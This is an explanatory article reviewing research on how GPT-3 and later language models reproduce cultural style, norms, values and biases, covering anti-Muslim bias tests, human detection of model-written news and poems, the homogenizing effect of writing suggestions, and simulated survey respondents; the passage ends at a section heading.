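# How well GPT-3 and later language models imitate human culture, and where the imitation fails

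## How a model trained on text comes to reproduce a culture

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, from which it learns which words tend to follow which others. GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI released in 2020, was much larger than its predecessors and wrote much more convincing prose. People wrote nearly all of its training text as members of particular cultures, with manners, jokes, prejudices and opinions about what matters in life. Computer scientists, political scientists and philosophers have since tested how much of this language models reproduce, for which groups of people, and where the imitation fails.

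### Predicting the next word

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, write a language model as a conditional probability distribution:

`p(x_n | x_1, …, x_(n-1))`

Each x is a token, a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The expression is the probability that token x_n comes next, given all the tokens before it. To produce text, the program computes this probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the end and repeats the process. Because the choice is partly random, the same opening can lead to many continuations.

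The context is the text that comes before the output, and conditioning means steering the output by choosing that text. In an example from Argyle and colleagues, "home" is likely to follow "Can you come" and "bananas" is not. Replacing "come" with "eat" makes "bananas" more likely than "home", although the model itself has not changed.

In longer texts, what comes next also depends on who is writing. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) isolates this effect with a toy encyclopedia written by three kinds of author. Some believe one set of statements, some believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each by a single author and with no author labels, and trained a small language model on them. The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but an article by the first kind of author does not,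 so a model that can identify the kind of author from the first few statements will predict the rest better. The trained model learned to make this distinction. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the model's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas set the internal state to the average for the first kind of author, the model produced that author's statements 89% of the time.

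The web is an encyclopedia of this sort with millions of authors. A weighted sum puts the idea in symbols:

`p(next word | context) = Σ p(author | context) × p(next word | author, context)`

The sum has one term for each kind of author. Each term multiplies the probability of that kind of author, given the text so far, by the probability that such an author would continue the text in a particular way. Changing the context changes the weight on each kind of author, and likewise on each kind of character within a text. Andreas gave a later version of GPT-3 an opening in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf drop in a vacuum chamber. In the model's continuations, Pat predicted that both would fall at the same rate when the opening made Pat a physicist, but expected the bowling ball to land first when it said Pat had never seen the demonstration.

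A model learns social norms in the same way. Knowing how employees address managers, or how guests respond to the offer of a second helping, makes the next word easier to predict, so training rewards a model for learning these patterns. It also learns prejudices that occur often enough in the text. Real models are less consistent than the toy one. Andreas quotes a GPT-3 sample in which the narrator says she never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, then recalls that her mother always made it for her. Argyle and colleagues still put the principle to practical use. They argued that GPT-3 contains many biases instead of one and that the right context can select among them. This is the reasoning behind their "silicon samples", sets of simulated survey respondents who each have a real person's background.

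### What went into GPT-3

When the context doesn't indicate who is writing, the model imitates whoever wrote most of its training text, so the composition of that text matters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. That was ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. About 60% came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that OpenAI filtered from 45 terabytes down to 570 gigabytes by keeping pages that resembled texts of known quality. Another 22% came from a second collection of web pages, 16% from two collections of books and 3% from English-language Wikipedia. OpenAI sampled the sources it rated highly more often, so training covered Wikipedia more than three times but less than half of the filtered Common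 Crawl.

By word count, 93% of GPT-3's training text was English. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) compares that figure with the mix of languages people speak and the mix on the web.

| | English | Chinese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training text | 93% | about 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Content of the web, 2021 | 44.9% | 4.6% | under 4.5% |
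| First language, share of world population, 2019 | 5% | 12% (Mandarin) | 6% |
| All speakers, 2021 | 1,348 million | 1,120 million (Mandarin) | 543 million |

About one person in six speaks English, even counting second-language speakers. Internet use does not explain English's large share of the training text either. In 2020, China had 854 million people online, India 560 million and the United States 313 million, yet English words outnumbered Chinese words in the training text by about 900 to one. People without internet access contributed least, and by the same paper's figures, access ranged from 98% of the population in Norway to 8% in Burundi.

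The 93% includes English from outside the United States, however, such as Indian newspapers, British forums and Australian statutes. Johnson and colleagues describe the sources as centred on the United States, which is plausible, but a count of words by language cannot establish it. The model's output is better evidence. Their experiments examined that output for value drift, a change in the values a text expresses when a model summarises or rewrites it.

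### A stereotype in the output

The best-known early evidence that GPT-3 had learned more than grammar came from a test of how it wrote about religion. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) gave the model the opening "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times. They counted 66 of the completions as violent because they contained a word from a list that included "shooting", "bomb" and "kill". With "Christians" in place of "Muslims", the rate was about 15%, and for some other religions it was lower. The weapons, settings and other details varied from one completion to the next, so the model was not repeating a handful of headlines.

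Brown and colleagues had already seen signs of this in their own tests. GPT-3 linked Islam more than other religions to words such as "Ramadan", "prophet" and "mosque", but also to "violent", "terrorism" and "terrorist". It had learned ordinary facts about the religion and a prejudice against its members from the same text. Much of that text was presumably written about Muslims by non-Muslims. When a corpus contains a lot of writing about a group but little by its members, a model will reproduce what outsiders write about the group more readily than how its members talk.

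Abid and colleagues reduced violent completions of a prompt about Muslims by putting a positive sentence about Muslims in front of it. With "Muslims are hard-working", about 20% of the completions were violent. Across fifty positive adjectives, the violent share fell on average from 66% to 46%. With the best six it fell to 20%, still above the rate for Christians. "Calm" made no significant difference. "Luxurious" worked well, largely because the stories turned to restaurants and money, so the added sentence seems to have changed the subject more than it weakened the stereotype.

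The keyword count of 66% probably overstates how often the model made Muslims the attackers. Hemmatian and Varshney (2022), in *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts*, read the violent completions in their own follow-up by hand. In 27% of them, the person named in the prompt did not commit the violence, and in another 16% it was unclear whether the act was a crime. These errors did not depend on the religion in the prompt, so they give little reason to doubt the gap between Muslims and Christians.

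### Base models and aligned models

The GPT-3 in these first tests was a base model, trained only to predict the next piece of text. Almost everyone who uses a chatbot today uses an aligned model, which is a base model trained further to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3. OpenAI asked people which of several outputs was better, then used their preferences as a reward signal to adjust the model. The resulting model, InstructGPT, differs from GPT-3 only in this extra training.

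In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at the AI company Anthropic, propose that a base model can simulate many characters, from real people to fictional robots, and that the extra training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users talk to. In terms of the weighted sum, most of the weight moves to a single author. The researchers are unsure how complete this account is, but it explains why results from base and aligned models need to be read separately. Both kinds of model have default values, which their output expresses when the context specifies no culture or person. A base model's default values come from the bulk of its training text, while an aligned model's also depend on the developer and the people who rate the outputs. Johnson and colleagues report that 74% of the raters for one early dataset, which OpenAI built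 to adjust GPT-3's values, were US citizens.

Alignment reduced the violence. When Hemmatian and Varshney repeated the test on InstructGPT, with 600 runs divided among Muslims, Christians and Hindus, Muslim characters committed a violent crime in about 3% of completions and the others in none. They then replaced the word for each religion's followers with invented names, such as Ayman Elamin for a Muslim. In 480 runs the violent completions rose to 18 for Muslim names, 8 for Christian ones and 4 for Hindu ones. The extra training had weakened the link between violence and the word "Muslim" much more than the link between violence and Muslim names. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023), in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, found that ChatGPT, InstructGPT's successor, produced violence after the plain word "Muslim" many times more often than InstructGPT had, though still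 less often than the original GPT-3. Developers of bias tests now routinely include religion, but *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) notes that relatively few papers examine it in depth.

### Style, norms and values

*Machine Culture*, by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, defines culture narrowly enough to test, as information that can affect a person's behaviour and that the person acquired from other people, for instance by watching them or being taught by them. Proverbs, recipes and a dislike of queue-jumping all count as culture under this definition, but something that one person finds out alone and never passes on does not. The definition suits language models because writing is one of the main ways people pass on such information.

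A model might copy a culture's style, norms or values, and success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. The style of a wedding speech, for example, includes its wording and rhythm, the stock opening and the raised glass. A cultural norm is a group's shared expectation about how to act or speak, such as the rule that the best man may tease the groom but should not mention former girlfriends. A value is a judgement about what is good or important, for example about whether a marriage chiefly joins two people or two families. In practice, people's values show in how they rank the things they care about. Most people in most places favour both safety and liberty, but they differ over which should give way when the two conflict.

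A model can use a culture's idioms without reflecting its values. Johnson and colleagues point to the Australian habit of calling conspicuously successful people "tall poppies", which signals suspicion of them, and to the Japanese saying that the nail that sticks out gets hammered down. Americans, by contrast, say that the squeaky wheel gets the grease. A model could use "tall poppy" correctly and two paragraphs later recommend self-promotion like an American business book, and a reader who checked only the vocabulary would still think the text was Australian.

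To check a model's values, researchers need a record of what people in different countries believe, and they most often use the World Values Survey. For more than four decades, its researchers have asked people about religion, gender roles, politics and social norms. The survey now covers over 120 countries, home to more than 94% of the world's population. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the results to draw a map that places countries with similar answers close together. Researchers can put the same questions to a model and see which countries' answers its own resemble. However, national averages hide large differences within countries such as the United States. The survey also can't settle what a model ought to say, because it records only what people think is right.

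### Conflicting values and private experience

The weighted sum suggests that imitation should have trouble in two situations. One is value conflict, where two cultures, or a source text and the model's default values, differ in how they rank the same goods. Suppose a woman is offered a better job abroad, but her widowed father wants her to stay nearby. Some families put duty to a parent first and expect her to justify leaving, while others put a grown child's own life first and think a good father would tell her to go. If she asks a chatbot for advice, it can't give a neutral answer, because even a compromise, such as two years abroad and then home, ranks one good above the other. If she mentions her background, the answer depends on whether that context outweighs the defaults. If she doesn't, the defaults determine the answer, and she may never notice their influence.

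The other is lifetime experience, meaning what a person has lived through and learned first-hand rather than from their culture. A man might arrive an hour early for every train because he once missed the last one to the hospital where his father was dying. His age, nationality and religion do not predict the habit, and unless he has written about it, no training text contains the reason. Argyle and colleagues claim that GPT-3 can reproduce the attitudes of groups, but they say this does not imply that it can simulate a specific individual.

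Hemmatian and Varshney's early experiments suggest that a model relies less on stereotypes about a name when it has information about the person. The names of real celebrities from non-violent fields led to fewer violent completions than invented names did. Given "Ayman Mohyeldin walked into a", the model used facts about Mohyeldin, a television journalist, and wrote a scene in which he introduces himself at a newspaper office. The same opening led to an armed robbery when the name was that of a less famous scholar of religion, about whom the model apparently had nothing to draw on, even though the scholar has left more text behind than most people.

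## Imitating a genre in news reports, poems and essays

A genre is a kind of text whose writers and readers share conventions. A short news report, for example, gives the main event first, attributes its claims to officials or other newspapers, and keeps the reporter out of the story. Language models are trained on web text, which contains far more examples of these conventions than of any one person's habits. Genre should therefore be one of the easiest parts of a culture to imitate, and it was the first that GPT-3 appeared to imitate with complete success.

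### GPT-3's news articles

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3's news writing with headlines and subtitles from 25 articles that were not in its training text, all from the news site Newser. They gave the model three earlier news articles, then a new headline and subtitle, and had it write the article. The examples were necessary because GPT-3 was a base model, and when given only a headline, it often treated the headline as a tweet and wrote replies. A program selected and formatted the output, so nobody could pick the best attempts.

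About 80 people in the United States judged each model. For each headline, they read either the original article or the model's and rated it on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine". The originals averaged 215 words. Accuracy was the share of correct answers, excluding "I don't know", so guessing would score about 50%.

Judges who aren't trying would also score near 50%, so Brown and colleagues added a deliberately bad model as a control. It had 160 million parameters, no example articles to follow and extra randomness in its choice of words. Participants scored 86% against it. Their scores against the real models generally fell as the models got larger.

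| Model | Parameters | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately bad control | 160 million | 86% |
| GPT-3 family | 125 million | 76% |
| | 350 million | 61% |
| | 760 million | 68% |
| | 1.3 billion | 62% |
| | 2.7 billion | 62% |
| | 6.7 billion | 60% |
| | 13 billion | 55% |
| Full GPT-3 | 175 billion | 52% |

The 95% confidence interval for the full model ran from 49% to 54%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. In a second test with longer articles, based on Reuters news, accuracy was again 52%, compared with 88% for the control.

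The judges had to say who wrote an article, not whether it was true. GPT-3 had no information about the events beyond the headline and subtitle, so it made up the rest. Its most convincing article, which only 12% of judges identified correctly, reported that the United Methodist Church had agreed to split over gay marriage. It placed the vote at the church's annual General Conference in May, but the conference normally meets every four years, and the vote took place at a special session in February 2019. A reader who knows how news sounds but doesn't follow Methodist affairs has no way to notice these errors.

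Later tests also found the style convincing. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), untrained judges could tell human writing from that of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, 57.9% of the time, but from GPT-3's only 49.9% of the time. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people, who could not reliably distinguish any of six newer models from human writers. Some of those models had as few as 7 billion parameters, about the size at which Brown and colleagues' judges still scored 60%. The newer test could have missed a small difference because each person made only about two judgments, but a model no longer has to be very large to imitate news style convincingly.

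### Poems that readers preferred

Poetry looks like a harder test, since readers expect a poem to be original. Porter and Machery (2024) ran the best-known experiment, in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. They asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for short poems in the style of ten poets: Chaucer, Shakespeare, Samuel Butler, Byron, Whitman, Dickinson, T. S. Eliot, Allen Ginsberg, Sylvia Plath and the contemporary American poet Dorothea Lasky. They kept the first five poems it wrote for each poet, whatever their quality. A poem could pass as human-written without capturing the poet's voice.

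Each of 1,634 participants read five real poems by one of the poets and the five imitations, and guessed whether the poet or the machine had written each. They were right 46.6% of the time. Another 696 participants rated poems for 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm and originality, and generally gave the machine's poems higher ratings.

An accuracy below 50% is more informative than it looks. Let h be the share of human poems that readers call human, and m the share of machine poems that they call human. With equal numbers of each:

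`accuracy = 1/2 + (h − m) / 2`

If readers could perceive no difference between the two sets of poems, h would equal m and accuracy would be 50%, however inclined they were to answer "human". An accuracy of 46.6% means that m was about seven percentage points higher than h. Over more than 16,000 judgments, such a gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, so readers did perceive a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

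Porter and Machery think that readers preferred the machine's poems partly because they were easier to understand. When participants explained their guesses, they wrote phrases like "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems. A ChatGPT poem states its mood or theme outright, which suits someone reading quickly. People who assume that a machine writes worse than a poet will then attribute the poem they enjoyed to the poet. Most participants (90.4%) read poetry a few times a year or less, although those with more experience were no better at guessing who wrote the poems.

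Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, accepts this explanation of the ratings but disputes the word "indistinguishable". One of the fifty machine poems was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. Of the other 49, 42 consisted of four-line stanzas, and nearly all had a regular alternating beat. Davis proposes a crude rule that attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. The rule is right about 88% of the time for both the machine's poems and the human ones. Its six mistakes on the human poems are a Ginsberg poem and the five real Shakespeare sonnets. Davis devised the rule after reading the poems, which would normally inflate its accuracy, but it also correctly classifies 85% of the 702 poems in a published anthology as human. Davis expects that readers would have scored very high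 if they had first seen five labelled examples of each kind.

The result holds outside English. For *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), Marklová, Vinš and colleagues had GPT-4.5 add a stanza to Czech poems, some modern free verse and some nonsense verse. Czech makes up less than 1% of a typical model's training text, yet 126 native speakers correctly judged whether a human or the model had written a stanza only 45.8% of the time. They rated the model's stanzas at least as highly as the human ones, but gave lower ratings to stanzas they believed a machine had written. One of the original poems, by Marie Iljašenko, is unrhymed and describes two old acquaintances meeting among tanks of luminous jellyfish. GPT-4.5 continued it in rhyme, using the stock romantic idea that time stops when two people's eyes meet. Its stanza is recognisably poetry, and closer to most people's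 idea of a poem than the original is.

With recent models, the outcome depends on the judges and on how much help the model gets. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), researchers coached a model through a poetry workshop, then showed its poems to 50 humanities students and graduates. These readers labelled 54% of the established poets' work as human and 52% of the model's, an accuracy of 51% by the formula above. *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026) used a stricter test, in which five native speakers majoring in Korean literature ranked poems in groups of three by how naturally they read as human work. Out of 80 possible points, the human poems averaged 48.8, GPT-5.2's unaided poems 26.2, and its poems written with guidance on form 45.0. The guided poems did not differ significantly from the human ones, but with 40 groups of poems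 and only modest agreement among the judges, this doesn't establish that they were equally good. GPT-5.2 is much newer than the model Porter and Machery tested, but its unaided poems still fell short when informed readers could compare them directly with human ones.

### One piece and many pieces

Readers who guess whether a person or a program wrote a single text are judging whether it is typical of its genre, or at least of their idea of the genre. Their guesses don't measure how varied the author's writing is. A program that had memorised one convincing sonnet would do as well as a poet if each reader saw only one sonnet, but it would fail if a reader saw two, because they would be identical.

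A model's overuse of certain words can be hard to notice in a single piece. *Do LLMs write like humans?* found that GPT-4o used words such as "tapestry", "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did.

Even at that rate, a word that people use once in a million words appears only once in 10,000, or in about one of every twenty 500-word pieces. Readers will usually see nothing odd in a single piece, but they will start to recognise the writer after reading a hundred.

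In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart and colleagues took thousands of English texts, from academic articles and news to fiction and podcast transcripts. They gave roughly the first 500 words of each to six models and had each model write the next 500. They then used a program to count 66 features of grammar and wording, and compared the models' text with what the human author had written next. The aligned models wrote dense, noun-heavy prose in every genre. They used present participial clauses ("she paused, weighing her options") at two to five times the human rate, and nominalizations, nouns made from verbs or adjectives such as "consumption", at one and a half to two times the human rate.

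Two of the models, both versions of Meta's Llama 3, were base models, and their rates were much closer to the human ones. This suggests that the style comes more from the extra training than from the original training text. The comparison is imperfect because the aligned models were told to match the style of the passage, while the base models received only the passage, but that instruction should have brought the aligned models closer to the human rates. OpenAI offered no base version of GPT-4o, so it remains a guess that the GPT-3 of 2020 was closer to human grammar than its more capable successors.

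A classifier using only the feature counts mistook just 4.2% of the models' texts for human ones. But accuracy dropped sharply when Reinhart and colleagues tried similar classifiers on scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5, and the classifiers trained on base-model text did no better than guessing.

Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, measured range more directly. They tested seven aligned models with downloadable weights on conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, stories and news. Each prompt described a situation, such as the speakers and the topic, without quoting the original text. The researchers turned every text into a list of 67 feature counts and compared whole collections with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

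`MMD² = S(human, human) + S(model, model) − 2 × S(human, model)`

Here S is the average similarity between texts from the two collections in the brackets. If the collections have the same spread of features, the terms cancel and the result is close to zero. A model that wrote the average human text every time would score badly, because its texts would be too similar to one another.

In all five genres, every model's texts differed more from the human texts than two samples of human texts differed from each other. Conversation was especially hard to imitate. Including up to three human examples in the prompt never closed the gap. The models' texts also varied less than people's in every genre except conversation, where they varied more. None of the seven models was among the strongest of 2026, but the larger ones did not consistently write more like people, so size alone may not solve the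 problem.

Repeated phrases add to the sameness of model-written text. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that models used a smaller range of words and phrases than people did. The phrase "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in the models' text, compared with 870 times in the human collection.

People's writing also becomes more uniform when a model rewrites it. Zhivar Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite thousands of human texts. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the research, this cut the variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%, while 87% of the texts kept nearly the same meaning by an automated measure. The preprint, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), also describes a sharp drop in variety across online platforms when ChatGPT appeared. This is weaker evidence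 than the rewriting experiment, because other things may have changed online at the same time. The writing also loses some of its personal character. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays that people wrote with models contained half as many pronouns as essays they wrote alone.

### Indian and American writers with the same assistant

If a model pulls everyone's prose towards one style, it matters whose style that is. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all lifelong residents of their country. Each wrote four short pieces in English: one on a favourite food, one on a favourite public figure, one on a favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 of the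 Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept with the tab key or ignore by typing on. The prompt given to GPT-4o named the topic but no country.

The researchers converted each essay into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its content and style. They compared pairs of essays on the same topic by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them.

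That rise could mean that Indians moved towards Americans, Americans moved towards Indians, or both moved towards GPT-4o. To distinguish these, Agarwal and colleagues compared essays written with suggestions in one country with essays written without them in the other. Suggestions brought Indian essays closer to unaided American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, a small shift, and American essays closer to unaided Indian ones by 0.12. Essays within each country also became more alike, which would happen if GPT-4o pulled everyone towards its own default style and that style were closer to the American one.

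A second analysis used a classifier to guess each writer's country. Suggestions reduced its accuracy from 90.6% to 83.5% across all the essays, and from 82.9% to 60% for the emails alone. Since 36 of the 65 people with suggestions were Indian, guessing "Indian" for every email would have scored 55%. The emails didn't mention festivals or dishes that would reveal the writer's country, so the classifier must have relied on subtler cues, such as how people approach a superior. The suggestions removed most of these cues.

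Better grammar doesn't explain the change, because suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups. A newer objection is that longer texts can score as more similar even when nothing but their length has changed. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same online comments to different lengths and found that, with one common type of embedding, average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. They see the main risk in studies that follow texts over time or compare texts of unequal length. The Indian and American essays were of similar length in all four groups, so length is unlikely to explain the result.

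The small sample is a bigger weakness. Each essay appears in dozens of pairs, so the thousands of similarity scores come from only 118 people. Tests that treat the scores as independent overstate how certain the result is. The Indian participants also came from Prolific, an online recruitment site with mostly Western users, and may have known American culture better than most Indians do. If so, the study would understate how far GPT-4o's style is from that of other Indian writers.

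GPT-4o's suggestions leaned towards Western culture. Its first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. Most Indian participants ignored these, although sushi appeared in three of the essays they wrote with suggestions and in none they wrote without. The suggestions had a clearer effect on how they described Indian subjects. One participant writing about Diwali without help described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. Another, writing with suggestions, mentioned lamps and fireworks but not the goddess, and described family gatherings, new clothes, gifts and a time "filled with happiness and warmth".

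## Answering as American voters of different backgrounds

A prompt can describe who is speaking, which the prompt in the Indian and American writing experiment did not do. If the imitation works, the model's answers should differ between descriptions in the same way as the answers of real people who fit them.

The strongest evidence that GPT-3 could answer as American voters of different backgrounds comes from the silicon samples of Argyle and colleagues, political scientists and computer scientists at Brigham Young University. Their work circulated in 2022 and appeared in *Political Analysis* in 2023. They were looking for what they called algorithmic fidelity, the extent to which ideas, attitudes and social background go together in a model's output as they do in real human groups. American politics is probably the easiest place to find it, since Americans write about politics a lot, and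 in English.

### One backstory per respondent

Argyle and colleagues turned each survey respondent's answers into a short first-person text, which they called a backstory. For an invented respondent, their template would give something like this:

> Ideologically, I describe myself as moderate. Politically, I am an independent. Racially, I am black. I am female. Financially, I am middle-class. In terms of my age, I am very old.

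The prompt then ended with the start of a list, such as words that describe Democrats, and GPT-3 continued it. The categories were crude. Anyone from 40 to 60 was "old", and "middle-class" covered incomes from $50,000 to $150,000. The researchers kept the first template they tried, so better wording might have improved the results.

Using real people's backgrounds also corrects for the fact that the writers of the training text are not a cross-section of the electorate. Argyle and colleagues took only the link between background and vote from the model, and took the backgrounds themselves from a representative survey:

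`P(vote) = Σ P(vote | background) × P`

Suppose there are only two backgrounds, with these invented figures:

| | Chance of a Republican vote, according to the model | Share of training text | Share of survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 35% | 80% | 50% |
| 50 and over | 55% | 20% | 50% |

Weighting by the training text gives a Republican share of 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 55% = 39%. Weighting by the survey gives 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 55% = 45%. The correction works only if the model's figure for each background is right. If the model wrongly gave older voters a 70% chance of voting Republican, the reweighted share would be 52.5%, and the survey of backgrounds would not reveal the mistake.

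Argyle and colleagues proposed four criteria for testing the link between background and answer. Readers should be unable to tell the model's responses from human ones (a "social science Turing test"). They should also be able to infer the speaker's background from the response (backward continuity). The response should follow naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content (forward continuity). Finally, the simulated data should show the same relationships between ideas, backgrounds and behaviour as human data (pattern correspondence). The researchers set no numerical thresholds. They asked for repeated support across many groups and kinds of data, so people can still disagree about what would count as failure.

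### Four words for each party

An earlier survey by Rothschild and colleagues asked Americans for four words describing Republicans and four describing Democrats. Argyle and colleagues created a simulated counterpart for each of 2,107 respondents. One simulated respondent, a young, white, upper-class man and strong Republican, described Democrats as liberal, socialist, communist and atheist. Another, an extremely liberal Hispanic man, described Republicans as ignorant, racist, misogynist and homophobic.

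The researchers then hired 2,873 people to judge 7,675 lists, some written by humans and some by GPT-3. The judges thought a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's, a difference that chance could easily explain. But each list had only four words, which gave the judges few clues, so this test is much easier to pass than one that uses poems or news reports.

The judges found personality traits in 72.3% of the human lists and 66.5% of GPT-3's, and rated 39.8% of the human lists and 41.0% of GPT-3's as extreme. They correctly guessed whether the writer was a Republican, a Democrat or an independent for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, compared with the 33% expected from blind guessing. GPT-3's lists therefore reflected the politics of the person in the backstory, though less clearly than the human lists did.

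Of the paper's three studies, this one is the most relevant to culture. The backstory named a party but contained none of the words its supporters use about their opponents. GPT-3 could produce "socialist" for one speaker and "misogynist" for another only because it had learned how each side talks about the other.

### Votes in three elections

Argyle and colleagues simulated votes using backstories based on respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters. Each backstory had up to ten items, including race, gender, age, church attendance, party and ideology. It ended with an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers recorded the probability that GPT-3 gave to each candidate's name. They counted a Republican vote if the Republican's probability was above 50%, then compared each simulated vote with the one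 the real person had reported.

The table gives two measures of the match. The tetrachoric correlation treats two yes-or-no variables as if each reflected an underlying sliding scale, and estimates how closely those scales are related, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none. The figure in brackets is the share of people whose simulated and reported votes agreed.

| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
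|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.90 (85%) | 0.92 (87%) | 0.94 (89%) |
| Strong partisans | 0.99 (97%) | 1.00 (97%) | 1.00 (97%) |
| Weak partisans | 0.73 (74%) | 0.71 (74%) | 0.84 (82%) |
| Moderates | 0.65 (77%) | 0.76 (78%) | 0.71 (77%) |
| Pure independents | 0.31 (59%) | 0.41 (62%) | 0.02 (53%) |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so the match for 2020 can't come from memorised results. GPT-3 estimated the overall vote share less accurately that year than in the two previous elections. It put Donald Trump's share at 47.2%, against 41.2% among the respondents, an error of 6 points compared with 1.3 in 2012 and 4.5 in 2016.

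GPT-3 predicts the votes of pure independents, who lean to neither party, barely better than chance. Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find these voters hard to predict, because they are torn between the parties and pay little attention to politics. That defence is fair, but the party item in the backstory also helps least with independents.

### Associations between twelve answers

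A model could predict votes well and still miss how other attitudes relate to one another. Argyle and colleagues therefore wrote up each person's answers to the 2016 survey as a mock interview. They gave GPT-3 eleven of the twelve answers and had it supply the missing one, repeating this for each question. With 4,270 respondents, this came to more than 50,000 interviews. The questions covered party, vote, education, religious services and feelings on seeing the American flag.

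Cramér's V measures how strongly the answers to two questions are associated, from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. "Out of One, Many" calculated it for each pair of questions, once from the human answers alone and once with GPT-3's answer in place of one of the human ones. The mean difference between the two was −0.026. Most individual pairs also matched closely, so the mean isn't small merely because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Questions that were weakly associated among humans were weakly associated in GPT-3's data too.

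In this main analysis, GPT-3 filled in one missing answer at a time for a person whose other eleven answers were real. This is easier than inventing a whole respondent with consistent views. Argyle and colleagues did not expect GPT-3's answers to match those of each individual person. Other researchers later made that comparison.

### How much the party label gave away

A backstory that contains the words "strong Republican" largely reveals how the person voted. When Argyle and colleagues removed items from the 2016 backstories, they found that GPT-3 could use either party or ideology to predict the vote, and that party worked better. With both removed, GPT-3 still predicted votes better from the other eight items together than from any one of them alone, so it was combining information. Including a few of the items, such as the person's state, made the predictions slightly worse.

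Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, found a similar dependence in ChatGPT 3.5. They gave it the backgrounds of ANES respondents and had it rate social groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Its error was about the same whether the prompt included only the person's politics or also demographic details such as age, race and income. When the prompt included only the demographic details, the error was much larger in ratings of the parties, liberals, conservatives, Muslims, and gays and lesbians.

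This is a serious weakness for polling, because a pollster who already knows a voter's party learns little from the simulated vote. It matters less for cultural imitation, because party is itself a subculture in the United States, and the word lists show that GPT-3 had learned a good deal about what goes with it.

Newer models can predict a person's vote without the person's party if they are given the person's ideology. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) simulated the same three elections with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with downloadable weights. Their profiles listed race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics, but not party. About 85% of the simulated votes matched the real ones, close to GPT-3's rate when its profiles included party.

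Yet the simulated vote share of some demographic groups was off by 10 points or more. A model can predict most voters correctly and still miss a group's vote share if most of its mistakes favor the same party. For example, a model that gets 15 of 100 voters wrong, 8 as Democratic and 7 as Republican, misses the group's vote share by only one point. With 13 wrongly Democratic and 2 wrongly Republican, it misses by 11 points.

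Qi and colleagues traced part of this error to stereotypes. Deleting gender from the profiles cut the largest error for any gender group by 42% with Claude and 22% with Llama, without lowering accuracy. Deleting education cut the largest error for any education group by 64% with Claude. Both models had evidently been giving these details too much weight. Deleting race, however, raised the average error across racial groups by more than 40%. Asking the model several times and taking the majority answer did not help, because the model tended to repeat the same mistake. Instructing the model to be fair could double the error for a group.

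### Accurate averages and too little disagreement

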